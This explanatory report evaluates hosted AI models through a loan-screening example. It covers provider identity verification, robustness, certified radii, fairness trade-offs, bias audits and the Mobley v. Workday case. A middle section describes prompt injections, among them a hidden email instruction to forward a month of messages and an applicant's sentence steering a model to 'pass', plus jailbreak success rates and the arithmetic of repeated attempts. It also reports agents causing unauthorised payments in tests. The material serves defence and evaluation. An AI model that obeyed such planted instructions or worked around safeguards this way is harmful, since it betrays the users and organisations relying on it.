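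Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Its detailed account makes accidental faults a credible explanation, but outsiders can't verify it without the weights or logs. The faults would have been hard to catch with the audits described above, because most of them assume that each request has the same independent chance of being misrouted, while Anthropic's routing tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same wrong server. When Zhang and colleagues simulated dilution in runs of about 16 consecutive requests, IRIS's detection rate fell from 100% to 77%.

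Anthropic has since switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, and said it would continuously test quality on the live service. The GLM-5.3 leak at Cloudflare a year later was a similar integrity failure, because customers received fluent answers to text they had not sent.

### Asking the provider for proof

A provider that wants to show which model it is running can offer stronger evidence than the model's answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor train a small add-on for each registered model. The add-on makes the model use a secret set of words slightly more often when it summarises its reasoning, and the auditor checks for those words. This identifies the model that wrote the summary, but a dishonest provider could still use a cheaper model to write the answer.

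*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography to check the calculation. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model it claims to run without revealing the weights. As the model generates text, the provider also commits to the scores the model gives possible tokens. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and afterwards demands proof of how far those scores were from the ones the committed model would produce at full precision. Rounding causes small, predictable differences, while quantization or substituting another model causes larger ones.

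The provider has to prove only the audited requests, which uses about 1% of the system's capacity. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the check detects only 1% of the bad answers, with no false alarms. Then εq = 0.001, and the formula for IRIS's budget gives about 3,000 audited requests for a 95% chance of catching the provider. The method can also reveal inflated token counts, which a customer can't detect from the text when the provider bills for hidden reasoning.

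This works only if the provider cooperates and can't recognise the auditor's requests. Attestation also needs the provider's cooperation, but it lets customers check the software before they send anything. Guo and colleagues put its overhead at about 20% on Nvidia's H100. Many chips that providers already use don't support attestation.

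## Robustness to ordinary variation and to deliberate attack

Attestation can show that the right model is running, but not how that model will handle applications unlike the ones the lender tested it on. Applications can differ because of ordinary variation, such as misspellings or a recession, but an attacker deliberately targets the model's weak points. A test that averages over many applications is therefore a poor measure of how well the model resists attacks.

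### Average case and worst case

Let f(x) be the model's decision on application x, and y the correct decision. Let P be the distribution of applications in the lender's test and Q the distribution of those it later receives. If the two differ, there is a distribution shift. The model's accuracy on the new applications is

A(Q) = Pr[f(x) = y], with (x, y) drawn from Q

The model is robust to ordinary variation if A(P) − A(Q) stays below a permitted loss, such as one percentage point, for every Q on a stated list.

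For deliberate attack, let S(x) be the set of all versions of x that an attacker is able to submit. The accuracy that matters is then

A_robust = Pr[f(x′) = y for every x′ in S(x)]

The application counts as a failure if the model mishandles any version in S(x), even if it would handle every other version correctly.

Suppose the lender compares two models. One reads the whole form, including the applicant's own explanation of why they need the money. The other uses only income and debts that a bank has confirmed. Their accuracy might be:

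| Model | Old applications | Applications in a recession | Old applications with the most damaging sentence an applicant could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the whole form | 90% | 88% | 5% |
| Uses confirmed figures only | 90% | 70% | 90% |

The model that takes the full application as input has learned which jobs and plans are risky, which helps in a recession, but almost any applicant can change its decision with persuasive wording. The other model receives no text, so wording cannot affect it, but it fails in a recession because it learned how income related to repayment in good years.

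Robustness to attack also covers accidents of the same kind. If no misspelling in S(x) can change the decision, a random misspelling in S(x) can't either. But a recession changes the correct answer without changing the form, so no guarantee about altered forms applies to it.

Both models score 90% on the old applications, so the lender can't tell from that score which one it has. Vidal and Ferry (2026) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that it is common for many models to reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features of the data.

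### Ordinary variation

A corrupted-input benchmark measures how far a model's accuracy falls when the inputs in a labelled test set are damaged in controlled ways. The best-known example for images is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, at five strengths each to a standard set of photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used image model of the time, classified about 76% of the clean photographs correctly and about 39% of the damaged ones. Those scores are dated, but the design is still useful because both tests use the same photographs and the same correct labels, so the damage accounts for the whole drop.

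A changed-population benchmark divides data by source instead of at random. In WILDS, a collection that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, one task is to find tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. A model trained on images from three hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of new images from those hospitals, but 70.3% of images from a hospital outside its training data. This drop is harder to interpret, because the new hospital's images might simply be more difficult. Training a second model on data that includes some of the new hospital's images shows how much of the gap remains.

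A tester can reword a text prompt while keeping the underlying problem the same. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. In one version they also added an irrelevant statement, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Current models are far better at mathematics, so this figure is also out of date, but irrelevant details are just as common in loan applications.

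Some newer tests measure how language models handle problems that arise in ordinary work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model receives a task that needs a web search but has no working search tool. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the models worked in simulated office software with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Astra caused harm, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol. With instructions on when to ask the user for approval, Astra caused harm in 3.0% of cases and Sol in 8.0%.

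OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. They also measure accuracy only under difficult conditions. Calculating the loss, A(P) − A(Q), would require results for the same tasks with clear instructions and simple permissions.

The lender can measure how much accuracy it loses to such changes. It takes 1,000 old applications, makes copies with misspellings or with monthly income in place of annual, and compares the decisions. Suppose that 30 correct decisions become wrong and 10 wrong ones become correct. Accuracy has fallen by only two percentage points, but 40 people would have received a different decision because of how they filled in the form. To test for a change of population, the lender can set aside applications from one district or one year while it adjusts its instruction to the model, and use them only at the end. Testing for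 a recession requires loans from a past recession, because editing forms can't reproduce its effects. The next shift may still be unlike any in the past data, so the lender also has to monitor live applications for change.

### Robust accuracy and certified distances

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) measures robust accuracy as the percentage of adversarial examples that the model classifies correctly. If a tester attacks 1,000 applications and the model still decides 550 of them correctly, its measured robust accuracy is 55%. The true figure may be lower, because a better attacker might have succeeded with some of the 550.

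To rule that out, someone has to prove that no allowed change works. Vidal and Ferry review methods that use a solver to search for a harmful change or prove that none exists. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them quickly, and the methods struggle with large models.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get a proof without looking inside the model. To classify a photograph, their method:

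1. makes many copies and adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,
2. runs the model on each copy, and
3. returns the label that came up most often.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that taking a vote over noisy copies of a photograph smooths out the jagged parts of the boundary between one label and another. An attacker can often find a region of wrong answers close to the original photograph. If that region is narrow, few of the noisy copies land in it, so it hardly affects the vote.

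Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and p_B the share that get the runner-up. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the safe radius as

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Suppose that σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so

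R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

No change shorter than 0.64 can alter the result, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

The proof relies on the vote shifting gradually as the photograph changes. Changing the photograph by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d, but the old and new distributions of copies overlap. In the worst case, the winner's share falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With p_A = 90% and σ = 0.5, a change of d = 0.3 reduces the share to no less than Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%, so the label still wins easily. At d = 0.64, the share could fall to 50%, and the runner-up could tie.

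In practice nobody knows p_A exactly. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the true share could be a little under 0.9. Replacing 0.9 with the 95% lower confidence bound of about 0.884 shrinks the radius from 0.64 to about 0.60. If a customer adds the noise outside the service, each copy is a separate request, so one certified answer costs as much as 1,000 ordinary ones.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, against changes of length less than 0.5. The labels of those photographs were correct, and no change below that length could alter them. This limit is very small. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a change of length √3, or about 1.73, which the certificate doesn't cover. Adding more noise increases the certified distance as long as the model still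 classifies the photographs correctly, but noisier photographs are harder to classify, so accuracy falls. The standard method certifies the same distance in every direction, and researchers have extended it to certify regions of other shapes.

### Why a certificate cannot cover meaning

A certified radius only helps if the attacker has to stay inside it. The small scoring model that a broker could copy with three queries had a weight of −0.5 on income and 0.8 on the loan, in units of $10,000, and a constant of −1.0. Suppose it flags every application with a positive total. An applicant with an income of $10,000 who wants $30,000 gets −1.0 − 0.5 + 2.4 = 0.9 and is flagged. The exact safe radius for this simple model is 0.9 divided by √(0.5² + 0.8²), or about 0.95. That guarantee is correct, but it doesn't stop the applicant from claiming to earn $18,000 more, which lowers the total to zero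 and avoids the flag. A certified radius is more useful for photographs, where an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to keep the changes small.

In text, the size of an edit is not a reliable guide to how much the meaning changes. "I have repaid my loans" and "I have not repaid my loans" differ by one word, and a model that gave both the same decision would be faulty. Yet an applicant can rewrite a whole page without changing any facts, and the decision should stay the same. A ball around the original text therefore includes sentences that should change the decision and leaves out paraphrases that should not.

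The mathematics doesn't transfer directly either. Normally distributed noise can only be added to numbers, and there is no word 0.3 of the way from "repaid" to "owed". A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and noise could be added to those, but the guarantee would still be about distances between the lists. A decision can also be certified against a fixed number of word replacements, but a dishonest applicant can add as many sentences as the form allows. Certifying robustness to every text with the same meaning would require defining S(x) as the set of those texts, and nobody has an exact test for whether a text belongs to it. Developers of language models therefore rely mostly on attacking them and counting how many attacks succeed.

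### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

OpenAI defines jailbreaks as prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The attacker is the user, who wants something that the model should withhold. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material that the model will process for somebody else. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. If the attack works, the assistant forwards them when the recipient asks for a summary of the inbox, and the attacker can target many assistants by sending the same email to many people.

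An applicant who adds a sentence to steer the lender's model towards "pass" is attempting what OpenAI calls an indirect prompt injection. OpenAI calls the injection direct when a user tries to override the instructions of the company that built the application, which is closer to a jailbreak.

The success rates below are for indirect injection. Each is meaningful only together with the number of attempts.

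| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 per scenario | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own attacks | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own attacks | 1 | 3.77% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% |
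| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from a February 2026 system card, as reported by the news site VentureBeat. The results depended heavily on the setting. No attack succeeded when the model was coding, but attacks usually succeeded within 200 attempts when it operated a screen. The 200 failed attempts in the coding test are, on their own, still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5%. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which adds that the rate stayed close to zero at 100 attempts.

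Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, built its newer benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and model developers. It held public competitions in which people attacked leading models, then removed duplicate attacks and kept about 1,800 that worked on several models. The attacks are meant to make a model do something irreversible, such as deleting data or sending money.

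A company's rank on this benchmark can be misleading. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, but Claude models without their specific defences against injection. Anthropic also notes that models used in the competitions usually do worse, because people tailored attacks to them. A model released afterwards faces attacks designed for its predecessors.

Jailbreak results are harder to summarize in one number because testers disagree about what counts as a success. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages measure refusals of single requests and don't measure how well either model resists an attacker who keeps trying.

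Anthropic hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to obtain exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. It never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions it ended up with one after a second, weaker model supplied the decisive parts. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing usable as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to extract information on 200 harmful or ambiguous questions and got something useful on two, both ambiguous.

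### How repeated attempts add up

Anyone with an account can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n = 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance and 299 for a 95% chance. To keep the risk over 100 attempts down to 1%, the developer would have to reduce p to about one in 10,000. A filter that stops 99% of attacks therefore mostly delays an attacker who can keep sending requests.

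Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for that older model at three budgets, which can be set beside the formula:

| Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time in half of all situations and never in the other half. The average success rate for one attempt is 1%. For 100 attempts, the formula gives 63%, but the actual rate is 43% because repeated attempts don't help where the attack can't work. The formula overstates the danger when targets differ in this way and the attacker repeats the same kinds of attempt. It can understate the danger when the attacker learns from each failure.

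The formula also helps compare figures based on different numbers of attempts. OpenAI's own attacks on Astra succeeded 0.21% of the time. At that rate, at least one of fifteen independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but the figure on Gray Swan's benchmark was 8.5%. Part of the gap must come from Gray Swan keeping only attacks that had worked on several models. Another possible reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red's evaluations for the internal test.

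TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that none of these rates is the probability that a particular customer will suffer a breach. That probability also depends on how many people attack. If the lender received 10,000 applications a month and 100 of them contained an injection as effective as OpenAI's, about four injections a month would succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol and about one every five months against GPT-6 Astra.

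### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to defend against over time, even if the model's general robustness doesn't improve. Developers learn what the attacks look like, train on similar ones and build filters to recognise them. An attacker who sees that an attempt has failed will try something different. The set S(x) in the definition of robust accuracy contains everything the attacker could submit, whereas a fixed test samples only what earlier attackers thought of.

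The Italian institute AI4I (2026) made roughly 50,000 attempts on each of several leading models with fixed templates, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from automated attackers that revised their requests after a refusal, and these usually succeeded within one or two revisions. AI4I concluded that the models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure", although testing with fixed templates alone would have made them look nearly safe.

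Blocking a known attack is weak evidence that a model will resist the next one. Anthropic added a filter to Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak that had led to US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is a good result for a repair, but an attacker who knows about the filter has no reason to keep using the technique.

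A larger collection of attacks does not necessarily make a model more robust. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more injection attacks left AI agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain many variants of the same attack. The number of distinct weaknesses found is more informative than the number of successful prompts, although someone has to decide which prompts count as distinct.

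A fair test gives the attacker the model's responses, a stated budget and the chance to change its approach. Anthropic lets an automated attacker call the model up to 400 times per task, tells it when a safeguard has blocked a request, and allows it to return to an earlier point in the conversation. A program then checks whether the attacker achieved its goal. Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5 in this test. OpenAI also uses attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns, and it counts the model as successful only if it withstands all n attempts in the attacker's budget. OpenAI kept some attackers out of Astra's training and used them only for testing, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise one opponent.

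Even an adaptive test gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a newer attacking model or a human expert with more time may find successful attacks that the test missed.

### What the service can add

Some defences lie outside the model, so the provider can change them without retraining it. Rate limits cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time, which reduces n. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, cutting an attacker from 100 attempts to 10 lowers the chance of at least one success from 63% to just under 10%. The limit works only if the attacker can't open more accounts, and the distillation campaigns Anthropic described used about 24,000 accounts. It also doesn't restrain attackers who practise on their own copy of a model with public weights.

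The provider's rate limits offer the lender little protection against its own applicants. An applicant has no account with the provider, and the injected sentence arrives in one of the thousands of ordinary requests the lender sends. The lender has to track repeated attempts itself, for example by noticing that the same person has applied 20 times with different explanations.

Account checks let a provider apply different safeguards to different customers. OpenAI makes its model more cautious for accounts it considers high-risk. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access and do beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity. Account checks make jailbreaks harder for unvetted users while allowing vetted researchers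 to work, but they don't protect against prompt injection, in which the account holder is the victim.

In several of its products, Anthropic scans material such as web pages for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. In Claude Code, a separate classifier also blocks actions that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. That would make the combination very strong, but it assumes that the layers' failures are unrelated. Suppose 5% of attacks fool the model and a filter misses 10% of attacks. If the failures are unrelated, 0.5% of attacks get through. If the filter tends to miss the same attacks that fool the model, up to 5% could get through. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one breach is 39% at the lower rate and over 99% at the higher one.

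The results for Opus 4.6 suggest that filters can stop some attacks but not all. In tests on a computer screen, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Filters also block some harmless requests, and Anthropic accepts more of these false alarms for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks.

The lender can also limit the damage from a successful attack. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act on a user's behalf. The lender's model only needs to read one application and return one word, so an injection can change "flag" to "pass" but can't send anyone's file to a stranger. To catch such a change, the lender could submit each application twice, once complete and once with only the confirmed figures, and have a person read those where the applicant's own words changed the answer.

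## Fairness between people, languages and customers

Even if the lender's model handled every misspelling and resisted every planted sentence, it could still make most of its mistakes about people from one district. In a hosted service, "fair" can refer to three separate comparisons, and a provider can succeed at one and fail at the others. Applicants want the model to treat their group no worse than other groups. People who write in Burmese want answers as good and as cheap as those given to people who write in English. The lender, as a customer, wants its share of the GPUs when another customer sends a flood of requests.

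### Definitions of fairness between groups

Suppose the lender's applicants come from two districts, north and south. Let G be an applicant's district. Let Y = 1 if the applicant would default and 0 if they would repay, and let Ŷ = 1 if the model flags them.

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of applicants in both districts:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = north) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = south)

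This condition does not depend on who would repay, which is useful if the lender distrusts its records of past defaults. But a model could meet it by flagging risky people in the north and the same number of people at random in the south.

Equal error rates compare only people with the same outcome. The model must wrongly flag the same share of reliable borrowers in each district and detect the same share of defaulters:

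P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = north) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = south)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = north) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = south)

Equal predictive value requires a flag to be right equally often in both districts:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = north) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = south)

These conditions matter to different people. A reliable borrower cares most about the false positive rate, because a wrong flag usually means they are denied the loan. A loan officer who reads the flags cares about predictive value. If 60% of flagged northerners would default but only 40% of flagged southerners would, the officer has a reason to treat identical flags differently.

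### Why the definitions conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It found that in Broward County, Florida, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who did not. Defenders of the score replied that a given rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2016) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both findings could be true, because one largely follows from the other.

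Her formula takes a few lines to derive. Suppose that a district has n applicants and that a share p of them, the base rate, would default. If the model detects a share d of these, it correctly flags npd people. If a share v of all its flags are right, there are (1 − v)/v wrong flags for every right one, so it wrongly flags npd(1 − v)/v people. Dividing by the n(1 − p) reliable applicants gives the false positive rate:

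FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v · d

If the lender requires v and d to be the same in both districts, only p can differ, and when it does, the false positive rate must differ too.

Suppose that 20% of northern applicants and 10% of southern ones would default, and that v and d are both 0.6 in each district:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
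| Correctly flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Would repay | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 4.4% |

A reliable northerner is more than twice as likely as a reliable southerner to lose a loan, even though the model's flags are equally accurate in both districts. The model also violates demographic parity, because it flags 20% of northerners and 10% of southerners.

The lender can equalise the false positive rates, but then either the accuracy of its flags or the share of defaulters it detects will differ between the regions. To raise the southern rate to 10%, it would have to flag 50 more reliable southerners. That would help nobody in the north, and only 40% of southern flags would be right. To lower the northern rate to 4.4% while keeping flags 60% accurate, it would have to detect only 27% of northern defaulters, compared with 60% in the south.

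Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that return a probability instead of a flag. They ask for three things:

- **Calibration.** Of the people in each district who receive a score of 30%, 30% default, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for reliable borrowers.** Their average score, x, is the same in both districts.
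- **Balance for defaulters.** Their average score, y, is also the same in both districts.

Calibration makes the average score in a district equal to its default rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p

For the north this gives 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2, and for the south 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.1. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means that the model must predict perfectly, scoring every reliable borrower 0% and every defaulter 100%. If the two default rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and the lender could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score. Kleinberg and his colleagues proved that the conditions can be met together only in these two cases. The result holds however the scores are computed, so it also applies to scores given by a human loan officer.

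The formula shows that COMPAS had to have some gap in false positive rates, but the difference in base rates explains only part of it. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal v and d, those base rates would make the false positive rates differ by a factor of about 1.6. The actual factor was almost 2, mainly because COMPAS detected 72% of Black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones.

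### Disputing the premises

The conflict needs unequal base rates, imperfect prediction and a demand for exact equality. Critics have attacked all three.

**Unequal base rates.** The recorded rates may be misleading. The lender has repayment records only for people it approved, so if it approved only the safest southerners for years, the south will look better than it is. It may also have charged northerners more interest and so caused some of their defaults. COMPAS has a related problem, because its records show rearrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) catalogues the choices and assumptions behind such measurements. The conflict remains even if the records are wrong, because the arithmetic holds for any set of records. But these doubts are a reason to correct the records or the interest rates before adjusting the model.

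**Imperfect prediction.** A better model harms fewer people. If v and d both rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the model would wrongly flag 20 northerners instead of 80, and 10 southerners instead of 40. The false positive rates would fall to 2.5% and 1.1%, but their ratio would still be 2.25, because it depends only on the base rates when v and d are each the same in both districts. Perfect prediction is impossible for loans, because some defaults follow an illness or a lost job that no application form could have revealed.

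**Exact equality.** Few regulators would object to a difference of one percentage point. If the default rates were 20% and 18%, the false positive rates in the example would be 10% and 8.8%, with no other change. With default rates of 20% and 10%, the false positive rates would be 7.4% and 5.9% if the lender could tune the model to give a predictive value of 65% in the north and 55% in the south, and detection of 55% in the north and 65% in the south. Andrew Bell and colleagues argued in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) that many models come close to meeting all the conditions once people accept small differences. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that as the permitted differences shrink towards zero, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction.

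The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) goes further and denies that fairness requires equal error rates. He imagines people who each carry a coin with a known bias, and a predictor that assigns each person their coin's exact chance of landing heads. Nobody could reasonably call this predictor unfair, yet its false positive rates will differ between two rooms that contain different mixtures of coins. Hedden concludes that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical conditions that could be necessary for fairness. His argument works well against treating every gap in error rates as proof of bias. It is less convincing for the lender, because an applicant's risk of default, unlike a coin's bias, may partly result from how lenders treated the district before.

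Chouldechova warns that equal rates between two large groups can hide differences within them. In the COMPAS data, the gap remained even among defendants with few previous offences. Someone therefore has to choose which groups to compare and at what level of detail. For a lender that rejects most flagged applicants, the false positive rate most closely measures the harm, so it makes sense to prioritise it while also monitoring predictive value.

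### What audits of hosted services have found

In face and speech recognition, unlike in predicting defaults, the right answer is usually already in the photograph or the recording. A service can therefore come close to perfect prediction for everyone, so the impossibility result does not justify a large gap between groups.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found such a gap in services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a person's sex from a photograph. The study used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall, the services were right about 88% to 94% of the time. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women it was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM.

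Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the earlier audit had not covered:

| Service | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 audit | 2019 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

The companies in the original audit had improved greatly, while the newly audited ones performed about as well as the original companies had in the first audit. This suggests that publicity helped, although a company could have improved more on this set of photographs than on others.

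Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a service gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers when both groups said identical phrases, so the services had trouble with pronunciation as well as with vocabulary or grammar.

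Large gaps have persisted in some systems. In December 2025 the UK government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software that police forces used to search a shared national database of faces. At one setting, 0.04% of searches for white people returned a false match, compared with 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. A stricter setting reduces false matches, but the *Guardian* reported that when police adopted one, the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces got the change reversed. The government said it had bought a newer algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in testing. If that result holds up in use, the gap came from the older software and is not inherent in face matching.

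Audits of language models are closer to the lender's case. Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) gave commercial models mortgage applications based on real US data and varied the applicant's race and credit score. In their main test, Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than otherwise identical white applicants to get the same approval rate. Telling the model to use no bias removed almost all the difference.

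The lender can't assume that the same instruction would work for its own model, or that any bias would favour the same groups. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) asked models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 to screen job applicants. With short, artificial prompts, instructions against bias worked. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to accept only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% despite such instructions. This time the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

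Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the lender has to test its own. It can submit pairs of old applications that differ only in a name or an address and count how often the decision changes. It needs more pairs to detect a smaller gap. This test shows whether the name or address itself affects the decision. It doesn't measure group fairness, because a model that ignores both can still flag reliable borrowers more often in one district than in others, for example by penalising a type of job that is common there.

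### Who answers for an unfair result

If the model wrongly flags an applicant, the applicant could blame the lender, which wrote the instruction and acts on the flags, or the company that supplied the model. A US court is considering a similar question about hiring in *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells employers online software for handling job applications, with optional features that score applicants. One feature compares the skills in a CV with those in the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

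Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected for all of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. His remaining claims concern disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, so he doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. Such a case typically starts from a difference in selection rates between groups, which resembles a test of demographic parity, and the defendant can then try to justify the practice.

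US employment law applies to employers and their agents, and Workday argued that it was neither. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024). She reasoned that if an employer used a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the program does not help decide whom to hire. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, do help make that decision by rejecting some candidates and recommending others. Lin also imagined a vendor whose tool secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not be discriminating intentionally, because they would not know about the screening, so nobody would be liable unless the law covered the vendor.

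The judge dismissed the claims that Workday had intended to discriminate and that it was an employment agency. She had to assume at that stage that Mobley's allegations were true, so she decided only that Workday could be liable.

In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the applicants share the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages older people, even if employers give its ratings different weight. More than 15,000 people have joined. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* reports that the court ruled in June 2026 that people who neither lived nor applied for jobs in California could still pursue claims under California law, because they allege that Workday runs the scoring from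 its headquarters there.

The applicants have had less success getting evidence. Workday has tested one of its tools for bias, but it can keep the data secret because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* that this data sits in separate, password-protected accounts, which Workday's contracts prohibit it from freely accessing. Customers want this isolation from a cloud service, but it also scatters the results of one company's scoring tools among many employers, none of which can see the whole pattern.

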